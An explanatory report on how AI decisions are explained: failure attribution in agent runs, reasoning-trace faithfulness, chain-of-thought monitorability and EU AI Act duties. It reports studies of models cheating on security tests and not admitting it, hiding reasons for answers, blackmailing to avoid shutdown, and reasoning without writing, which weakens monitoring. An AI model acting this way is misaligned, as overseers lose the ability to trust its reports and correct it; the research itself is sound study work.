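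| Action at step 3 | Probability that the agent chooses it | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Select K7 | 60% | 0% |
| Select M2 | 30% | 90% |
| Ask the customer which booking to cancel | 10% | 90% |

Attribution could now explain why the agent preferred K7 to M2, and the last column shows that the choice decided the outcome.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) finds step 3 by having the agent redo each step, and everything after it, many times. With the numbers above, redoing step 3 leads to success in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the reruns. Redoing step 1 or 2 gives about the same rate, because the agent then also repeats the choice at step 3. From step 4 onwards, every rerun fails. Shah therefore picks step 3, the last step at which a new decision can still make the run succeed.

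Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Redoing one step at a time would then give each step the full blame, so Shah also computes Shapley values, which divide the blame between them. Shah has validated both methods only on small artificial models with known answers.

An analyst can also replace a step with a better one. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose corrections and attributes the failure to a step if at least one correction to it leads to success. But the agent might have succeeded on a second try without the correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore takes the success rate after a correction and subtracts the success rate after a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues from there.

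Canale and Soulis asked 13 current models to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop by changing one action in each. The best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, and every model failed to repair the same five runs. A repair can work at a different step from the original error. In the Denver run, making the agent reread the customer's request at step 8 might save the booking, even though the mistake was at step 3.

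These tests are stricter than checking agreement with annotators. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that, on older test sets, simply naming the last step as the decisive one is correct 67% to 96% of the time.

Reruns are informative only if the software restores the earlier situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this at 24 points in simulated runs where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Runs restored from snapshots that looked identical gave different results from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, the results matched at all 24 points. The restored copies had always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed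 the problem.

An airline also can't cancel real bookings a hundred times to explain one mistake. It would need a simulated copy of its booking system.

### Scores for whole tools and sources

An analyst can also score entire tools rather than tokens or messages. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with different subsets of its tools, compares each answer with the original and estimates each tool's Shapley value. With eight tools, this takes about 130 runs. Removing the top-ranked tool reduced similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-ranked tool. The test was easy, though, because the prompts were tasks such as "Calculate (5+6)*3" that mostly depend on a single tool. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies the same idea to the steps of an agent's written procedure.

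Tools often work in a chain, which makes the scores harder to interpret. If a cancellation requires a booking lookup, a fare check and a cancel command, each tool gets a Shapley value of only a third, even though the task fails without it. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) warns that indispensable tools can look unimportant for this reason, and removes one tool at a time instead. This leave-one-out method gives each of the three tools the full score of 1. Shapley values work better when information is repeated, as in sentences A and B.

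Removing a tool can also change more than the analyst intends. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) examines tools that give an agent access to the state of its environment. Without the booking lookup, the airline's agent can no longer see the customer's bookings, so the lookup would get a high score in almost any run, whether or not the agent read them correctly.

Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, designed influence scores for ordinary users that need no reruns. By default, a source's score is a weighted average of four quantities:

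- the similarity in meaning between the source and the final answer (40%)
- its average similarity to the agent's reasoning steps (30%)
- the share of those steps that are at least moderately similar to it (20%)
- how few reasoning steps lie between the source and the answer (10%)

In a demonstration, an agent advised a fictional mathematics student to become a policy analyst. The student's social media profile had the highest score, 0.74. When the user excluded that source and ran the agent again, it recommended data scientist instead.

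Anbalagan and colleagues state that the scores are not causal and don't add up to a total. Similarity can be misleading. In the Denver run, the fare rules for K7 would score well because they resemble the final message about K7, even though they didn't influence the choice of the wrong booking.

The researchers checked the ranking in three scenarios with invented data. Removing the top source always changed the answer more than removing the bottom one. Similarity to the original answer was 0.72 to 0.78 without the top source, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 without the bottom one. They report no repeated runs, which would have shown how much the answers vary by chance. In a separate survey, 46 of 50 participants said the ranking helped them understand and trust the recommendation, which is evidence of plausibility. The button that excludes a source and reruns the agent seems more valuable than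 the scores, because it lets users test the source's effect directly.

### Explanations built from execution traces

An execution trace can be far too long for a customer or an auditor to read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn it into a structured report in four stages:

1. A language model splits the user's goal into separate requirements, such as checking that the booking to be cancelled is the flight to Denver.
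2. For each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled, judging by its next action, and which ones the log supports. Every proposal has to cite an entry in the log.
3. Ordinary code rejects proposals without valid citations. It then flags mismatches, where the agent acted without evidence or ignored evidence it had.
4. A language model turns the report into a short narrative and may not add anything to it.

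The researchers produced reports for 548 traces of agents answering questions and compared a sample of them with reports a human annotator had written from the same traces. On average, their reports matched 82% of the annotator's entries. When they asked the same language model to fill in the whole report from a single prompt, the result matched 6%.

The scoring was strict, counting an entry as an error if any detail was wrong, and the baseline, a single prompt to a small model, was weak. The annotator also used the researchers' own format, so the comparison shows that the software fills in the format well, but not that the format captures what caused the agent's behavior. However, human raters judged that about half of the narratives a model wrote directly from the trace were unfaithful to it, while none of those based on the structured reports were.

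The method can explain only what the log contains, and it doesn't judge whether the agent's final answer is correct. In the Denver run, the fare check at step 4 shows that the agent treats the booking as settled, although the airline's records don't support K7 as the flight to Denver. The method also accepts the agent's own notes as evidence, and it classes a requirement supported only by those notes as "self grounded", which doesn't count as a mismatch. If the note at step 3 reads "K7 is the flight to Denver", the report might not flag a problem. A careful reader could still see that the only support for K7 is the agent's own note.

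## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

The bank in the loan example could also just read the reasons that the model wrote. Whether they explain the recommendation depends partly on when the model wrote them, because three different texts can look alike:

- The reasoning trace comes before the answer. It is part of the input from which the model generates the recommendation, so it can influence the recommendation.
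- A justification comes after the answer, for example when a loan officer asks the model why it rejected the application. It can't have influenced a recommendation that already existed. Some systems also delete the trace before the user's next message, so the model has to construct a reason from the application and its own recommendation.
- A displayed summary is a shortened version of the trace that a product shows to its users. Usually another model writes it, and it may omit a reason that was in the trace.

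Claude's description of the school method for adding 36 and 59 was a justification, so the example is evidence against trusting justifications but not against trusting traces.

A trace can influence the answer without reporting everything else that influenced it. Suppose the model would have recommended approval if it had not written "high risk of default". The trace influenced the recommendation, but it may have left out another reason, such as that the applicant rents. A trace might also list everything that mattered, even though the model would have made the same recommendation without writing a trace. Researchers test for influence by changing the trace and for omissions by changing the prompt.

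### Changing the trace

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened, paraphrased and added mistakes to the reasoning traces of Claude models. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the reasoning traces of three open models. They used 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The inserted sentence was about leaving that item out, and gave either an extreme reason, hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model then continued as if it had written the sentence itself. The experiment produced 45,000 answers, 15,000 without inserted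 text and 15,000 for each kind of reason. The table shows how many still named the expected item.

| Model | No inserted text | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The request was the same in every condition, so the inserted text must have caused the change. This rules out the possibility that traces never affect the answer. However, the inserted sentence was a direct instruction about the answer, and most sentences in an ordinary trace are not. Macar and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary traces. They kept parts of traces that a model had written itself and found that a hint's influence had gradually passed into them.

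### Asking the model why

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item. The researchers counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. When the inserted reason was extreme, only 8% of replies did so. Others gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to include scientists from different fields.

The paper counts the replies from every run with inserted text, including runs in which the model had named the item anyway and had nothing to disclose. The "at most" columns exclude those runs, on the assumption that all disclosures came from the rest.

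| Model | Extreme reason: reported | At most | Plausible reason: reported | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 7% | 35% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 19% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 16% |

The main result holds after this correction, since more than 90% of the replies after extreme reasons still do not disclose them. The result for plausible reasons is less clear, because DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed them more than half the time.

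Hao and colleagues describe the behaviour as concealment, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. Developers train models not to express hatred of humans, which would discourage a model from repeating the extreme reason wherever it came from. The higher disclosure rates for plausible reasons fit this explanation. The researchers also found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity while writing its replies correlated with a pattern associated with flattering the user. The correlation of 0.56 was the strongest for any item, so it is weak evidence about a typical reply.

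Whatever the cause, a loan officer who asks a model for its reasons afterwards can't rely on the reply. Newer models have the same problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

### What traces leave out

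To find out whether a trace reports everything that influenced an answer, researchers need to know about at least one influence in advance. The standard experiment therefore adds one to the prompt:

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because there the hint probably caused the switch.
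4. They count how many of the traces in these cases acknowledge the hint.

Young credits the approach to Turpin and colleagues in their 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to write long traces. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. The researchers also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. When this training led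 models to exploit hints more often, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models, 498 questions and similar hints, and recorded 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged the traces by different criteria.

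The criteria for judging a trace matter a great deal. For the main results, Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second procedure accepted a trace if it contained a phrase that pointed to the hint, such as a remark about what the professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Trace depends on the hint (main judge) | Telling phrase or panel vote |
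|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79% | 88% |

The gap between mentioning a hint and relying on it is largest for the professor hint. Nearly all of these traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but the main judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. Someone reading the traces would usually have learned that the hint was there, but not how much it mattered. This is a smaller failure than never mentioning the hint, but the single figure of 54% doesn't distinguish between the two.

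Chance also affects the results. In another condition, Young moved the target answer to the top of the list without adding any text, and the models switched to it in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches after the earlier-conversation hint were equally accidental, the hint had no influence in those cases. Excluding them would raise the share of traces that mention its influence from 36% to about 50%.

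A perfect score on the test would show only that a trace included the one influence the researchers had added, not that the trace was complete.

### What an omission means

A trace can leave something out without stating anything false. If the bank's model writes that the missed payments suggest a high risk, that statement may be true and the missed payments may have contributed to the recommendation, even if the trace doesn't mention that the applicant rents. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for one answer, and the trace might accurately report the arguments it found. The paper also warns against relying only on keyword searches of traces, since a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

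How often a model acknowledges a hint can also depend heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model given a helpful hint may also have worked out the solution itself, so omitting the hint doesn't necessarily make the trace misleading.

This defence has limits. If renting was the deciding factor, a declined applicant who reads only about missed payments gets a true but badly incomplete explanation, and paying on time next year might not be enough to get the loan.

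### Tasks that require writing

The best reason to take reasoning traces seriously is that some tasks are too hard for a model without them. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing the next token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model can read the result back and continue from there. If a model can calculate $1.0175^{20}$ only by writing out a series of products, those products are part of how it reached the answer. A reader can check them and may find where the model went wrong.

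The argument covers only what a model needs to write, so the trace may still leave things out. It also requires evidence that the content of the text matters, and not just its length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told to answer competition mathematics questions at once, without written reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question raised its score by 12 percentage points. The numbers carried no information about the problem, so the extra tokens must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the model more room to compute.

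Traces can be useful even when they are incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's trace for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also recommends monitoring traces, but alongside other safety methods because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. It warns that the opportunity to monitor traces may not last. If a trace mentions an applicant's religion, a bank would have good reason to investigate the model, but a trace that omits religion doesn't show that the model ignored it.

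### Reasoning without writing in late 2026

The argument from necessity applies to fewer tasks than it did a year ago. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

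One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. AISI measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without written steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached about 6 minutes at most, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, from science questions to programming and puzzles. It estimates how long a person would take to do tasks that the model can solve half the time without writing out its reasoning. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The figure is rough because many of the tests had become too easy. The short-answer tests alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, which fell to 19 minutes when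 the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed the model would score zero on them.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-6 Astra answered 89% correctly without written reasoning, up from 64% for GPT-5.5. The most accurate of Young's 12 models also scored 89%, but with written reasoning. GPQA Diamond supplied 198 of the 498 questions in Young's hint experiment, so the strongest models no longer need written reasoning to answer many of the questions that researchers use to test it. Other tasks remain hard without it. GPT-6 Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 24% of the crosswords without written reasoning.

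OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity, which comes from the average log-probability of the tokens that in fact come next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

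For the continuation "all the" in the earlier example, the log-probabilities sum to −1.08, so the perplexity is $e^{0.54}$, or about 1.7. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.7 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out their steps, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation. Developers lower perplexity to make their models more capable in general, so it will be hard to avoid improving this unwritten reasoning too.

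OpenAI says some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. This would let the model perform more sequential steps before it has to write anything, which would weaken the assumption behind the argument from necessity.

A loan officer could judge the three-sentence application in a minute or two. If the time estimates carry over to such judgments, a current model can make the recommendation without writing any reasoning. Any reasoning it does write may still influence the recommendation, but the bank can no longer infer this from the difficulty of the task.

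### What users of a product can read

Most users of commercial models can't read the trace. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiment because the companies don't make the raw traces public. Young obtained both traces and answers from all 12 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models.

In 2025, DeepSeek's chat product showed DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning trace, while OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini showed summaries. Anthropic showed raw traces for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but began summarizing long ones with Claude 4. Companies change these displays between versions, and a chat product may show something different from what developers receive through the API, so a bank has to check the current documentation for the exact product it uses.

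A user who sees only the final answer can miss influences that the reasoning trace mentions. Young searched the traces and final answers for words related to the hint and found them, on average, in about 88% of the traces but only 29% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. But the prompt asked the model to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced it, so a short answer that omits the hint is not surprising.

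A summary could fall anywhere between these two figures, depending on what the summarizing model keeps. A bank that ran the hint experiment on a closed model could still see whether the hint changed the recommendation. But if the summary didn't mention the hint, the bank couldn't tell whether the trace had mentioned it.

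## Attribution scores and reasoning traces compared directly

In the three-sentence loan application, the Shapley values of 3, 3 and 2 show how much each sentence contributed to "Reject". A reasoning trace can give reasons why missed payments should count against an applicant, but it doesn't quantify each sentence's contribution. If it covers only the missed payments, it also leaves out a quarter of the effect.

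### When the trace and the scores conflict

Suppose another application gives the applicant's income and postcode. The model rejects it, and the trace argues that the income is too low for the loan. The analyst's attribution scores are 3 for the postcode and only 1 for the income. Several things could explain the conflict:

- The trace is incomplete. The model associates the postcode with default, and this affected the recommendation without appearing in the trace.
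- The baseline hides the effect of income. If the analyst replaced the income with the average for all applicants, and this applicant earns close to the average, income gets a low score however heavily the model relies on it.
- The scores and the trace answer different questions. If the analyst held the trace fixed and rescored the word "Reject", the scores understate the influence of the income, which the trace repeats, but not that of the postcode, which it never mentions.

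To find out, the analyst can change only the postcode, have the model write a new trace and recommendation, and repeat this 100 times, then do the same with the income. If a different postcode lowers the rejection rate from 90% to 40%, and the new traces still mention only income, the original trace was incomplete. If the rate stays near 90%, the postcode's attribution scores were too high, and the analyst should check the baseline and how the rescoring worked.

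Both explanations can also be right. The postcode may make the model more likely to write that the income is too low, and that sentence may then lead to the rejection. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when a small Qwen model screened résumés. Changing the candidate's name changed how often certain arguments appeared in the traces, and some of those arguments shifted the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran paired tests on seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They used software to generate potentially relevant attributes, write two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and check whether the traces cited that attribute as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. In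 one pair, the model cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio when it rejected one version, but approved the other, which had the same ratio, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

Religion was mentioned in the traces for only 12.4% of the pairs in which the decision flipped. That figure probably understates how often the traces disclosed religion's influence, because some borderline decisions flip after any change of wording. The reported significance level implies about 350 flipped pairs, roughly 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were accidental, about as many of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 flips caused by religion. Religion was mentioned in the traces for about 43 pairs, so even if all of them were among those 90, the traces disclosed its influence less than half the time.

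The test has weaknesses. A rewritten application can differ in more than the intended attribute, and the researchers' quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason. The check on the traces also misses indirect references, such as mentioning a trait that stands in for religion.

### Asking models which inputs matter

The first comparisons used a model's own list of important inputs instead of a reasoning trace. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to give every word an importance score. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from deleting one word at a time.

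No method was clearly best. When ChatGPT made its prediction first, its own scores and LIME both reached 0.27 on comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence after removing the highest-scoring words, while single-word deletion reached 0.20. The methods differed greatly in which words they marked as important. LIME needed an average of 183 requests and about 20 minutes per explanation, while ChatGPT produced its own scores along with the prediction.

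These tests could hardly have separated good scores from bad ones. ChatGPT returned no probabilities, so the researchers used the confidence it wrote in its answer, which was usually a round number such as 0.8. Deleting one word left this number unchanged for 54.5% of the words when ChatGPT made its prediction before scoring the words, and for 82.6% when it scored them first. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because analysts who can get log-probabilities avoid this problem.

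AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, made the comparison on financial data. Four small open models estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay, or that a finance worker's licence would lapse. The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 cases from each dataset, which took about 440 model calls per loan. They then asked the models whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral impact, and compared the replies with the direction of the SHAP values.

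Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt, while random guessing would reach 33%. The disagreement may partly reflect an ambiguous question in the prompt, which was about a feature's impact on the classification task in general, not about any particular company. A "positive" impact could mean that a high value makes bankruptcy more likely, that it is good for the company, or that the feature helps with the classification. The SHAP values also depended on probabilities that the models wrote out as text, as in the ChatGPT study.

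*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* contains a clearer conflict. All three language models it tested answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio counts against a borrower. For Gemma-2-9B, however, the SHAP values turned positive at high ratios, indicating that these ratios raised the model's estimate of the chance of repayment. Changing only the ratio in a set of applications would show whether high ratios really raise Gemma's estimate or whether the SHAP baseline produced the effect.

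### Whether an answer and its explanation use the same inputs

A measure called CC-SHAP avoids asking the model to name its important inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compute which input tokens led to the answer and which led to the explanation, then compare the two:

1. The software estimates Shapley values for the answer and divides each one by the sum of their sizes, so that answers with large and small totals become comparable.
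2. It does the same for every token of the explanation and averages the results.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists.

If $p_j$ is token $j$'s share for the answer and $e_j$ its share for the explanation, the measure is

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j p_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the inputs contributed to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions, 0 means that the two lists are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposites. In the postcode example, income has a 0.25 share in the answer and the postcode has 0.75. If the explanation draws only on income, CC-SHAP is 0.32.

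The measure is less sensitive to smaller omissions. In the three-sentence application, the shares for the answer are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. An explanation with equal shares for the two reports of missed payments and none for renting still scores 0.90.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task and about four minutes of computation per example. On the three tasks in their main results, average similarity scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, and most were within 0.15 of zero. The scores may be this low partly because of noise, since the software sampled only about two coalitions per input token, and random errors in either list tend to pull the similarity towards zero.

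Parcalabescu and Frank stress that CC-SHAP, like the earlier tests they compared it with, measures self-consistency, not faithfulness. They consider agreement between the inputs that influence the answer and those that influence the explanation necessary for faithfulness, but not sufficient. For example, the bank's model might write that renting counts in the applicant's favour when the sentence about renting actually made "Reject" more likely. Because the same sentence also made the words of the explanation more likely, CC-SHAP would score this as agreement even though the explanation is false.

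A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. The measure averages over the explanation's tokens, so an accurate explanation can get a low score if it has one sentence on the main reason and five on a minor one.

### Which explanation better predicts the model's behavior

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this test to compare attribution scores with models' own reasoning. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Given a question and a model's answer, GPT-5-mini predicted how that model would answer a second question about the same passage. It made each prediction with and without an explanation of the first answer.

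To create the attribution-based explanations, Hong and Roth used MExGen to score the sentences and words of the passage and inserted the top-scoring ones into a fixed template. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
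| Top-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Top-scoring sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Top-scoring evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Top-scoring word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

For Llama 3, the sentence with the highest attribution score raised accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. But when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor, the gain from the top-scoring sentence fell to 3.9 points, while Llama's reasoning still added 17.9.

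Part of the gain from reasoning may depend little on which model wrote it. GPT-5-mini's prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't include the passage, so any explanation that quotes or summarizes the passage supplies missing facts. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for its own answers.

In one of the paper's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning given to GPT-5-mini already notes that the passage doesn't mention this office. If many question pairs overlapped like this, GPT-5-mini was often reading the answer instead of predicting it. The test also measures utility, not faithfulness. For a bank, the safest conclusion is that whole sentences are more useful to a reader than isolated words.

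### Attribution over the reasoning itself

An analyst can also treat the sentences of a trace as features and ask which of them the answer depended on. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this by rerunning the model from different points in the trace:

1. They cut the trace just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. They keep the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
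3. They discard continuations from the first set that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, and measure how much the final answers differ between the two sets.

If the bank's model rejected the loan in 95 of 100 continuations with the sentence "This suggests a high risk of default" and in 60 of 100 without it, the sentence would have raised the rejection rate by 35 percentage points.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, ranked calculations highest. A plan is of little use to a model that has to answer immediately, because the plan's role is to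 determine which calculations the model does next.

The traces averaged 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence of a typical one takes about 14,400 continuations. Removing a sentence may also fail to remove its idea, because the model can express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the trace. They studied four models in a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", from which a reader would probably have concluded that self-preservation was the motive. But removing that idea had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

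Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by hand or copied from other traces usually changed the decision less than replacements the model generated at that point. A test that inserts artificial text can therefore make a trace look less influential than it is.

Rerunning the model from the middle of a trace can't show how the postcode influenced the answer, because the postcode is still in the prompt in every run. The analyst has to change the prompt as well, or use a method such as Walker and Ewetz's CAGE, which estimates the influence that passes from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer.

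| | Attribution scores for the prompt | Reasoning trace | Attribution over the trace's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much did each part of the prompt change the target score, compared with a baseline? | What steps did the model write before its answer? | Which of those steps changed the answer? |
| Access needed | Probabilities or repeated answers; weights for gradient methods | The raw trace, which many products hide | The raw trace, and a way to restart the model partway through it |
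| Cost | From one backward pass to thousands of runs | Nothing beyond generating the trace | About 100 continuations per sentence |
| Readability | Clear for a few sentences, poor for hundreds of tokens; gives no reasons | Ordinary prose, sometimes very long | Readable sentences with a score for each |
| Known ways of failing | Unsuitable baselines, repeated facts, influence hidden by a fixed trace | Missing influences, stated reasons that had little effect | Removed ideas that return later, unnatural edits, influences that bypass the trace |

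## What EU law requires to be explained

A supervisory authority, a loan officer and a declined applicant need different kinds of explanation from a bank that uses AI. EU law deals with them separately, in the AI Act of 2024 and the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says one reason for the newer law is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone applying for a job or a public benefit.

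Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The duties to document and explain apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as sorting job applications or assessing an individual's creditworthiness.

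| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | When it applies to a loan system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | provider | authorities | technical documentation | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 12 | provider | whoever monitors the system | automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | provider | deployer | instructions for interpreting outputs | 2 December 2027 |
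| Article 14 | provider, then deployer | the person overseeing the system | the means to understand and override outputs | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | deployer | affected person | an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 on paper, but unsettled |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | the organization responsible for the data | the person the data describe | information about the logic of an automated decision | already applies |

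### What providers must document and hand over

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimizes for and "the relevance of the different parameters". In a credit model, the parameters might be factors such as income. In a language model, "parameters" usually means billions of learned weights, and nobody could state the relevance of each one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, lets smaller companies supply the documentation on a simplified form.

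Almost everything in Annex IV describes the system as a whole, so it resembles a global explanation. An authority could read all of it without learning why a bank declined a particular applicant.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people notice risks and monitor how the system performs in use. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include details such as the database searched and the people who checked the match. It does not specify whether a loan system's log must contain the full prompt and answer. A log showing that an officer confirmed "Reject" after 20 seconds would still reveal something about the model's role in the decision, but not why the model recommended rejection.

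Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", any technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output. A system without such a capability must still meet the general requirement that deployers can interpret its output, though its provider could argue that there is no capability to describe.

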